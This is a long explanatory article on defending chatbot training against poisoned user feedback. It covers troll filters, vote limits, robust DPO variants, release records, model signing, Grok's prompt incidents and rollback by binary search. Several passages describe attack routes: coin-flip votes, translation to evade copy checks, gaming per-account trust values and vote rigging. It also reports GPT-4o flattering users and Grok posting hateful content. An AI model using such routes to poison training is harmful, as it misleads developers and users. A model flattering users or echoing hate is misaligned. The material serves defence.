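score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose two users give the same label to a borderline message, with f at 0.4 and α at 0.5. If g is 0.9 for the first user and 0.2 for the second, their scores are 0.65 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the first user's label and discards the second's.

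The table shows the finished classifier's error rate on clean test messages. "Gaslight" trolls contribute only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all safe.

| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who label everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
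| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that user-level methods work best, but with ordinary trolls, removing whole users did worse than removing individual examples, because even trolls gave some correct labels. Removing the worst users and then the suspicious examples from everyone else gave the best results. This combined method found 83% of the troll examples, compared with 68% for the example-level filter, but almost half of what it removed was good data.

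No filter worked better than ordinary training against gaslight trolls. Removing suspicious users eliminated 63% of the trolls' examples and no good ones, but the error rate rose. Ju and colleagues suspect that the classifier had too little to learn from, because nobody had labelled messages like these correctly. A coin-flip attacker benefits from the same lack of correct feedback, because hardly anyone else votes on statements about Wags.

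They also tested the methods on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Again, bad messages were easier to find when the methods took a user's other messages into account. But this test covered messages, not votes on the chatbot's answers.

### Limits on each account

The simplest defence is to cap how many votes each account can contribute to a training run. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the effect of such a cap on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public votes. Leaving out the cost of preparing the attack, the attacker pays

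cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of a vote

where N is the number of votes needed, m is the most that one account may cast, and the brackets mean rounding up. In the experiments of Hillel and colleagues, 100 poisoned votes were enough for a statistically significant effect on multiple-choice answers. If each account may contribute five votes per cycle, the attacker needs 100 / 5 = 20 accounts. At an assumed price of $2 each, they would cost $40.

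If the developer keeps old votes in the training data, a patient attacker may need only one account instead of 20, because that account can supply all 100 votes over 20 cycles. That would take almost four years with updates every ten weeks, but only about four days with updates every five hours. A monthly or yearly limit on each account's votes would prevent this.

The limit also discards honest votes. The leaderboard paper suggests basing it on normal activity, such as the median user's, but about half of honest users would exceed a limit set at the median. Requiring a phone number makes accounts more expensive for attackers and costs most honest users nothing, though some people may behave differently if they are not anonymous. A developer that separates votes from user IDs for privacy, as Anthropic does, must apply the limit first.

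### User reputation

A developer can instead give more weight to people whose past votes were reliable, but it needs some way to judge them. Companies that employ annotators often include test questions with known answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that this doesn't suit a chatbot, because users choose their own prompts. They propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and recording how often each person prefers the stronger model's answer:

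P(user prefers the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

μ is the chance that a careful person prefers the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. If μ is 0.74, a user who always judges carefully should choose the stronger model's answer in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and one who clicks at random should choose it in about 25.

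Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. In the setting with μ at 0.74, they removed the 20% of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness before training with DPO. The trained model's answers beat the original model's in 64% of comparisons, up from 60% without the filter. Knowing each user's true attentiveness would have raised this to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference.

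The method requires showing people answers from a weaker model, and it can't assess users until they have made enough comparisons. It is also designed to catch careless users, not hostile ones. Someone who votes carefully 45 times and lies five times would still choose the stronger model's answer about 35 times out of 50, and careful users often score that low by chance.

Newer methods try to learn from unreliable people instead of ignoring them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust value for each annotator together with the reward model. A positive value means the annotator's labels count normally, a value near zero means they hardly count, and a negative value reverses them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does something similar for each comparison, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

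P(recorded label) = w p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the true preference matches the label. A w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 1/2 makes the label irrelevant, and 0 reverses it completely.

Reversing a user's votes makes sense when that user is always wrong. But if each account has a single trust value for all subjects, an attacker who knows this could cast obviously bad votes to make that value negative, then vote for the truth on one subject. Training would reverse those truthful votes and favour the falsehood.

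### Suspicious prompts

The coin-flip attack leaves traces in the prompts, which may be easier to recognise than a dishonest vote. A developer could group prompts with nearly the same meaning and limit how many votes count from each group. This would also discard honest feedback when thousands of people ask about the same news story.

Rewording the prompts may be enough to avoid a limit on repeated prompts. Hillel and colleagues tried several versions of their prompt, such as picking a random bit or playing a game. Mixing them made no significant difference in multiple-choice tests and slightly strengthened the attack in open-ended ones. The leaderboard paper estimates that a ban on repeated prompts would cost an attacker about $2.20 per vote on Chatbot Arena, because each new prompt requires a new classifier to recognise which model wrote the answer. Someone poisoning feedback doesn't need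 that classifier, and a language model can reword a prompt for almost nothing.

A more direct defence is to discard votes on answers that the prompt dictated. Software could compare the two texts and ignore the vote if most of the answer appears word for word in the prompt. This would catch the basic coin-flip prompt, although the main experiments by Hillel and colleagues do not include any defence. It would also discard many legitimate votes on proofreading and code editing, where a good answer repeats most of what the user supplied. An attacker could evade the check by writing the false sentence in another language and asking for a translation. To get insecure code, the attacker might only need to ask for a program that works with an expired security certificate, since the model could then write the dangerous setting without copying it.

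A language model can judge feedback more flexibly than a text comparison can. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a filter that first finds feedback in real conversations and drops the praise. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, then keeps only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the filter discards the correction, because most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't ask for a vegan one. Such a filter could reject votes on coin flips as irrelevant to anyone else. But an attacker can submit a false correction that looks useful to everyone, and the filter would have to know the facts to reject it.

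*Learning through Discernment* (2026) adds a check on whether the user expressed an opinion at all. A small model learns only from reactions that it judges to be clear verdicts, after deciding whether each verdict is positive. Judging reactions can be hard even when users are honest. The model that trained the small one mistook about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval, although it had written them itself.

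### Trusted raters and delay

A developer can also ask trusted raters to check a sample of users' votes, but a random sample is likely to miss a small attack. If 100 of a million votes are poisoned and raters check 1,000, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one poisoned vote. Checking every vote would be too expensive. Cai and Li also note that users often know more about the subject of their questions than hired annotators do.

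Random checks are much better at exposing sincere votes that mislead training. If 10% of votes reward flattery, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 of them. Paid raters have less reason to reward flattery, so their ratings should visibly differ from the original votes. But the raters must be honest and knowledgeable. A malicious annotator can approve harmful answers, as Rando and Tramèr assumed, and an honest one may not recognise an insecure line of code.

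Waiting before training on votes gives a developer time to learn more about them. After a month, anyone can check whether the Federal Reserve really announced an emergency rate rise. The developer may also have closed some of the attacker's accounts for other reasons, and it can then delete the votes from those accounts if it has kept a record of who cast each vote. The delay also makes attackers wait longer to find out whether their votes worked.

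Delaying training means using older feedback. With a four-week delay, Cursor would train Composer on reactions to a version about 134 releases old, but its method works best with feedback on the current version. Waiting also does not help against a false claim that nobody checks, such as one about an invented animal.

### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

A developer can change the training method to tolerate false labels instead of finding them. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each label has the same chance ε of being reversed, where ε is below one half. They look for a loss that, on average, equals the DPO loss for correct labels.

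Let L be the ordinary loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. Try a new loss that takes A times the loss for the recorded label plus B times the loss for its opposite. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives AL + BL′, and wrong with probability ε, which gives AL′ + BL. The average is

[(1 − ε)A + εB] L + [(1 − ε)B + εA] L′

For this to equal L, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. Solving the two equations gives A = (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) and B = −ε / (1 − 2ε), so

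corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label ] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, L is 0.40 and L′ is 1.11. Ordinary DPO has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1.11, or 0.471. The corrected loss is 0.311 when the label is right and 1.199 when it is wrong, which averages to the intended 0.40.

The correction needs more data when more labels are wrong. For a simple type of model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of pairs required grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

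In one experiment they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the labels at random. The average score for positive tone was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean data. But the developer has to know or estimate ε, and this experiment reversed the labels in exactly the way the method assumes.

An attacker's false labels are concentrated on particular subjects. If 100 labels in a million are false, ε is 0.0001 and the corrected loss is almost identical to that of ordinary DPO. But if the attacker supplied every label about Wags, the error rate on that subject is 100%. The method assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, and that this chance is below one half, so it does not treat labels about Wags as less reliable than any others.

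Setting a higher ε as a precaution strengthens the effect of a false label. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, one false label pushed Sydney up with a force of 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the corrected loss pushes with a force of 0.0625, a quarter more. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that reversed pairs have a stronger effect with their method. They accept this because correct labels also count for more and outnumber the false ones, but correct labels may not be in the majority on the attacker's chosen subject. This helps explain why the method hardly weakened the attack in PoisonBench.

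### Training that limits the worst case

Most newer methods are also designed for random errors. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that the corrected loss and a simpler alternative still performed noticeably worse when 20% or 30% of labels were reversed at random. Its own method lost less quality by weakening updates that conflict with the current direction of training and by limiting the influence of a few extreme pairs.

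In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) instead assume that an attacker chooses up to K labels to reverse. Like Kusaka and colleagues, they study a simple model in which training adjusts only the weights of fixed features. Reversing a pair's label changes the slope of the loss by exactly βv, where v is the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights are. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each reversal could do, without knowing which labels are false.

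Yang and colleagues' method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect. It may remove honest pairs and leave false ones, but the remaining labels can do only limited damage. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on this damage that holds for any choice of K labels. A softer version gives the K pairs less weight instead of deleting them.

Trim-K was tested on 160,000 preference pairs with 30% of the labels reversed. The test used KL divergence to measure how far the trained model's preferences were from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the largest effect, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO and 0.018 with Trim-K. This is an ideal case for the defence, because Trim-K removes the same pairs that the attacker chose.

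A second attack was designed to push the model towards a particular set of preferences. Against this attack, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding Trim-K to the penalty reduced the divergence by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118.

The developer must also guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, training loses useful data. In further tests with fewer false labels, losing clean data sometimes did more harm than the attack. The proof does not cover language models whose features change during training, or attackers who add their own pairs.

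### Giving raters reasons to answer truthfully

Some researchers try to make dishonest feedback pointless. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators who understand how training combines their labels can have a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose five people rate how detailed they want answers to be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true preferences are 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the average, which is 5.4, the person who wants 8 can raise it to 5.8 by claiming to want 10. The median would be 5 with or without that exaggeration.

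*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to training. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by lying, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows a small gain from lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between removing the incentive to lie and the quality of the final model. The median example shows one reason, since the median also doesn't reflect how strongly the last person honestly wants more detail. An attacker with 20 accounts can still move the median, because the accounts count as 20 people.

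The survey also discusses how to pay raters for truthful answers when nobody can check those answers. The simplest scheme pays two raters when they agree, which encourages them to give the answer they expect others to give. In the Bayesian truth serum, raters also predict how common each answer will be, and they earn more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 20% of raters will choose an answer and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus even though most raters disagree with them.

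Payments can improve the work of annotators who want the money, but are unlikely to stop someone who is willing to buy accounts. Most chatbot users receive no payment. Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with credit points or badges.

### Honest people who look like attackers

Filters for unusual votes will also flag honest people with unusual opinions or knowledge. A pharmacist may reject an answer about drug doses that most users like, and speakers of a minority language may dislike answers that others find natural.

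*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common ways of detecting bad annotators on tasks that involve personal judgement. Most spammers gave labels that looked much like those of good annotators, and those the methods could reliably find tended to follow a fixed pattern. Honest annotators were often more varied than the spammers. Filtering out unusual labels could therefore remove people with minority opinions while leaving most of the spam.

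Even an accurate filter flags mostly honest people when attackers are rare. Suppose a product has a million honest users and one attacker with 20 accounts. A test that catches every hostile account but wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag 10,020 accounts, of which only 20 are hostile. Deleting all their votes would remove only 1% of the data, but mainly from people whose preferences differ from the majority's. The next version would then suit them less well, which could make their votes look even more unusual.

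Developers can reduce this harm by lowering the weight of unusual votes instead of deleting them, or by having people review groups of accounts that promote the same claim. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends modelling differences between people explicitly and collecting more detailed labels, so that training does not treat every disagreement as an error. But accommodating more unusual preferences also makes it easier for an attacker to disguise malicious feedback as a real preference.

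### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers have tested few of these defences against attackers who try to get round them. The trolls in Ju and colleagues' study followed fixed patterns, Cai and Li simulated only careless users, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reversed labels at random. The guarantee for Trim-K covers attackers who know the method, but the experiments used attacks chosen in advance. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) tests RankGuard, a defence for search systems that learn from clicks, against attacks that include an adaptive one.

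The clearest tests concern voting on Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard paper describes a detector that calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast the same series of votes, and flags the least likely 1%. It caught simulated attackers who promoted one model and voted at random on the others, but attackers who used the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters on the other models easily avoided it.

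The researchers then added random errors to the published ranking. Attackers who copied it also copied the errors, so the detector could again recognise these attackers. Larger errors exposed more attackers but made the ranking less useful to the public. A chatbot developer has no such ranking to alter, and an attacker can ask another language model which answers most people would prefer.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a filter that removes votes contradicting the models' usual win rates. The strongest attacks still raised their chosen model by more than six places. According to the leaderboard paper, an attacker with enough money is almost impossible to stop, because they could hire many real people to vote. The paper therefore judges a defence by how much it adds to the cost of an attack.

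## Recording and signing each version

Some false feedback will get past any filter, so a developer also needs to be able to trace which feedback went into each version. A release record makes this possible by listing everything the developer used to build the version. Without one, a developer who discovers a planted falsehood can't tell which feedback introduced it or which other versions were trained on that feedback.

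| Item | What the developer stores | A fault it would help to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The exact checkpoint from which training began | A falsehood inherited from the last version |
| Training data | A fixed copy, noting which version wrote each model-written answer | The goblins in GPT-5.5 |
| Feedback batches | A number for each batch, its dates, the filters used and a code for each account | Coin-flip votes from one user |
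| Reward signals | Every reward model and its weight in the total | GPT-4o's flattery |
| Code | The software that trains the model and the software that runs the product | The deleted reasoning in Claude Code |
| Settings | Learning rate, random seed, default thinking effort | Claude Code's lower effort |
| System prompt | The full text that the model receives | The word limit in Claude Code |
| Test results | Scores and individual answers, with the settings used | Negative flips behind a good average |

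The developer has to save a fixed copy of the data because a live database changes whenever someone votes or deletes a chat. If a user has a right to deletion, the developer must also delete the chat from the saved copy and should record that something was removed. Replacing each user's ID with a random code lets the developer see that 200 votes came from one account without seeing whose account it was.

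Test results are hard to interpret without the settings used to produce them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A record containing only the first result would be misleading about a product that runs the model without reasoning to save money.

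Even a complete record may not let a developer rebuild the same version, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that make different mistakes. Developers should therefore keep the finished weights as well as the record.

### How a hash reveals a change

A record is useful only if nobody has altered it or the files it describes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing file.

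A developer could calculate one hash for a whole dataset, but a mismatch would not show which part had changed. A tree of hashes solves this. Suppose a dataset has four batches of feedback with hashes h₁ to h₄. The developer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results:

h₁₂ = hash(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = hash(h₃, h₄)

root = hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)

If someone reverses a single vote in batch 3, h₃, h₃₄ and the root change, while h₁₂ stays the same. An investigator with the old tree can follow the differences down from the root to batch 3. A tree over 1,048,576 separate votes has 20 levels below the root, so finding one altered vote takes about 20 comparisons. The developer can also prove to an auditor that a particular vote was in the dataset by supplying the vote and 20 hashes (640 bytes).

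Hashing can detect only changes made after the developer calculates the hashes. If a hostile vote is already in the batch, the developer hashes it along with the honest ones. Someone who can edit both the data and the record of hashes can also hide a later change by replacing the old hashes with new ones.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature prevents that kind of replacement by anyone who lacks a secret key. A small example from RSA, an older signature scheme, shows how this works. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. If a file's hash is 4, the signature is the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by dividing 16³ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. If the file has changed and its hash is now 5, the check fails. Anyone could work out the secret number from numbers this small, so real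 RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a project that applies signatures to AI models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced its first full release in April 2025. The project's leaders come from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Its software works as follows:

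1. It hashes the model's files and lists the hashes.
2. The publisher signs the list and distributes the signature with the model.
3. The recipient's software checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list, as the package description for *model-signing 1.1.1* explains.

Publishers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity. The examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* have the recipient state which identity they expect, so a valid signature from anyone else fails the check. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. A company that monitors the log could notice if someone else signed in its name.

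NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, to build signing into model publishing.

A successful signature check confirms who signed a model's files and that nobody has altered them since. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes too far in saying that it confirms a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". The check does not show whether the training data were clean. A company can sign a model without knowing that an annotator planted a backdoor in it, and OpenAI could have validly signed the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

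Signing more of the release record would help with this. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by the GitHub user ralphbean, separates the signature on a model from two other signed statements, one describing how the developer built the model and one listing its components, including the training datasets. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, also treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, a developer with these component lists can find every model trained on it. But a signature only protects a list from later changes, so the list must be accurate and complete when the developer signs it.

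Signatures also do little for people who use a model over the internet. These users never receive the weights, so only the provider can check that the right files are running.

### Grok's published prompts

xAI, as SpacexAI was then called, began publishing one part of its release record in 2025, after a series of faults in Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users could already get Grok to show them its system prompt. In February they noticed a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and said that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported.

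On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review of prompt changes. The company promised to prevent prompt changes without review, to have a team monitor Grok's answers day and night, and to publish its prompts on GitHub, which keeps a dated history of every edit. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company restored the previous prompt.

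Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. A change to the published prompt seemed to explain this. Lucas Hansen of the AI education nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that xAI had changed the prompt the day before. The new version instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid well-supported "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

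xAI's own investigation blamed something else. Its statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), traces the fault to an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code that runs before Grok receives a post. The update accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. Staff found the harmful lines by ablation, the method Anthropic later used on Claude Code's prompt. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the conversation engaging. Together they led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

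In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the line about offending people does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. xAI updated that history by hand, and he recommends updating it automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt.

The public record therefore did not prevent the July failure. It may have misled outsiders, who could see one suspicious instruction but not the ones that xAI blamed. They still can't tell whether the published instruction contributed. The record was more useful for following repairs. Later that month, Willison (2025) could read on GitHub the exact wording of new instructions meant to stop Grok from taking its identity and opinions from web searches about itself.

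A prompt history also omits changes to the rest of the system. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The cause could have been new training or some other control outside the prompt.

A signed record of the whole version could have caught the July fault if xAI had also checked it while Grok was running. Just before each request, the software could have hashed the fixed part of the complete prompt and compared the result with the hash in the record. The old instructions that had returned to the prompt would have changed the hash and raised an alarm. Signing each set of instructions separately might not have helped, since xAI had presumably approved the old ones at some point and their signature would still be valid.

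The May fault needed a different control, because someone who can bypass the review may also be able to approve a new record. Stricter reviews, such as those Anthropic introduced for Claude Code's prompt in 2026, work only if the software blocks any change that has not passed them.

### Why customers need fixed versions

Outside developers who build products on a hosted model depend on the provider to keep it the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The comparison was possible because OpenAI still offered both versions of each model. The table shows results for GPT-4.

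| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising 500 prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Telling 500 primes from 500 other numbers (revised test) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that passed the tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions from a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

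The result for prime numbers attracted the most attention and was the most misleading. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that neither version did the divisions. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime".

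Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers to their test. The June version scored 51.1%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer, and the March version scored 84.0%, which may not reflect real skill. The added non-primes came from the whole range between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of non-primes are divisible by 2 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30. A model could therefore score about 84% on the revised test by rejecting only numbers that end in 5 or an even digit and calling all others prime. The revised test can't show whether GPT-4 used that shortcut.

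Fewer of the June version's programs passed the automatic judge because the model put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the study shows a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. That distinction is important for judging whether OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, but it is little help to a company whose software passes GPT-4's code straight to another program, because the product stops working either way. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, mainly because the newer version capitalised the answer.

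Random variation doesn't explain changes this large. When Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, between 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers differed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

#### What providers offer in 2026

Developers can avoid such surprises by requesting a snapshot, a version whose weights do not change. OpenAI puts the date in the names of many snapshots, as in "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Some other names point to whichever version the provider currently prefers. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

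Developers can keep using a snapshot while they test its replacement, but only until the provider withdraws it. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for just a few months. The servers and software that run a snapshot can also change. In 2025, a wrong server setting put Thai characters into Claude's answers without any change to the model's weights. Developers who need a version to stay available indefinitely can download an open model, keep its files and run it themselves.

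Ordinary users of a chat product generally can't choose a snapshot, and most can't see when the product's system prompt changes. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that only two of the eight companies it examined, Anthropic and xAI, published the prompts of their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but left out descriptions of the model's tools.

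### Rules for systems that keep changing

Medical regulators have had to decide how much a product may change after they approve it. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in 2022 lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

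- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

For example, a company whose software finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a separate set of images. The company can release the new version without another application only if it passes this test. The plan would not allow the company to make the software look for tumours, because that would be a new use.

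OpenAI had made no such commitment before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so its managers could decide how much each test counted after seeing the results. But this kind of plan suits a device with one narrow task and a clear measure of success much better than it suits a chatbot.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act deals with feedback more directly. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. If such a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The article also requires security measures that include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any particular filter. It is less clear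 how the rule on continued learning applies when a developer collects feedback, trains offline and releases a separate new version.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

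## Returning to an earlier version

When a version turns out to be faulty, a developer with a complete release record can repair it in six steps:

1. Put the last version without the fault back into service, with its own system prompt, settings and code.
2. Stop training on new feedback, but keep collecting it.
3. Find the data that caused the fault.
4. Delete those data from the feedback store and from every dataset copied from it.
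5. Retrain from a checkpoint saved before the bad data entered training.
6. Test the result for the original fault and for regressions, then release it gradually.

OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. Stopping the training as well matters most where retraining is automatic. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, the fault could return the same day if a developer restored an old version but left the training running. Finding the bad data is usually the hardest part of the recovery.

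### Search by halves

Suppose that the faulty version was trained on 64 batches of feedback and that one of them caused the fault. Testing the batches one at a time could take 63 retrainings. It is much quicker to go back to the old checkpoint and retrain on only batches 1 to 32. If the fault appears, the bad batch is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the rest. The next retraining uses half of the batches that could still be to blame. Each retraining halves the number of possible batches, so six retrainings find the bad one.

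A developer that has stored every version can first search them for the fault, without retraining. Cursor's cycle produces 48 versions in ten days, and a binary search would find the first faulty one in six tests, provided that the fault persisted in all later versions. The developer would then need to check only the data new to that version.

The search fails when the fault depends on several batches together. Suppose an attacker spread 100 false votes evenly over the 64 batches, and the fault appears only if training includes at least 60 of those votes. Each half contains about 50, so training on either half alone doesn't produce the fault. If the cause is a combination of two batches, such as 10 and 50, the developer can still find them by searching each half while including all of the other. This takes two retrainings to discover that neither half is enough and five to search each half,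 or 12 in total. The method doesn't help when the false votes are spread over every batch.

The search can also go wrong by chance, because training twice on the same data gives different models. If each test gives the right answer 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Retraining three times at each step and taking the majority result raises this to 84%, but takes 18 retrainings.

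Even six retrainings may be too many for a large model. If each takes two weeks, the search lasts twelve weeks. A developer with enough hardware can run all six at once, which takes less time but the same amount of computation. The developer numbers the batches from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary. The first retraining uses every batch whose first digit is 1, the second uses every batch whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the fault appears only in the second and fifth retrainings, the faulty batch is 010010, or batch 18.

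### Tracing a bad output to its causes

A developer can also start from one bad output and look for the training examples that caused it, instead of testing whole batches. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that discards clean examples until only the poisoned ones remain. It estimates how unlearning each example would change the model's weights, then splits the examples into two groups so that those within each group have similar effects. Next, it fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one group. If the copy is at least as confident in the bad output as the original model, that group was not responsible, so the method discards it and splits the remaining examples again.

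Shan and colleagues tested this method on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of attack. On average, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples. The search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. But in the image attacks that used false labels, the attacker supplied 10% of the training data by default. A hundred votes among a million would probably be much harder to separate.

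Newer methods work on language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes one that adjusts the model towards the output in question and, separately, away from it, then compares the two resulting models' loss on the training data. This avoids a separate, compute-intensive calculation for every example, and the results closely matched those from models retrained from scratch.

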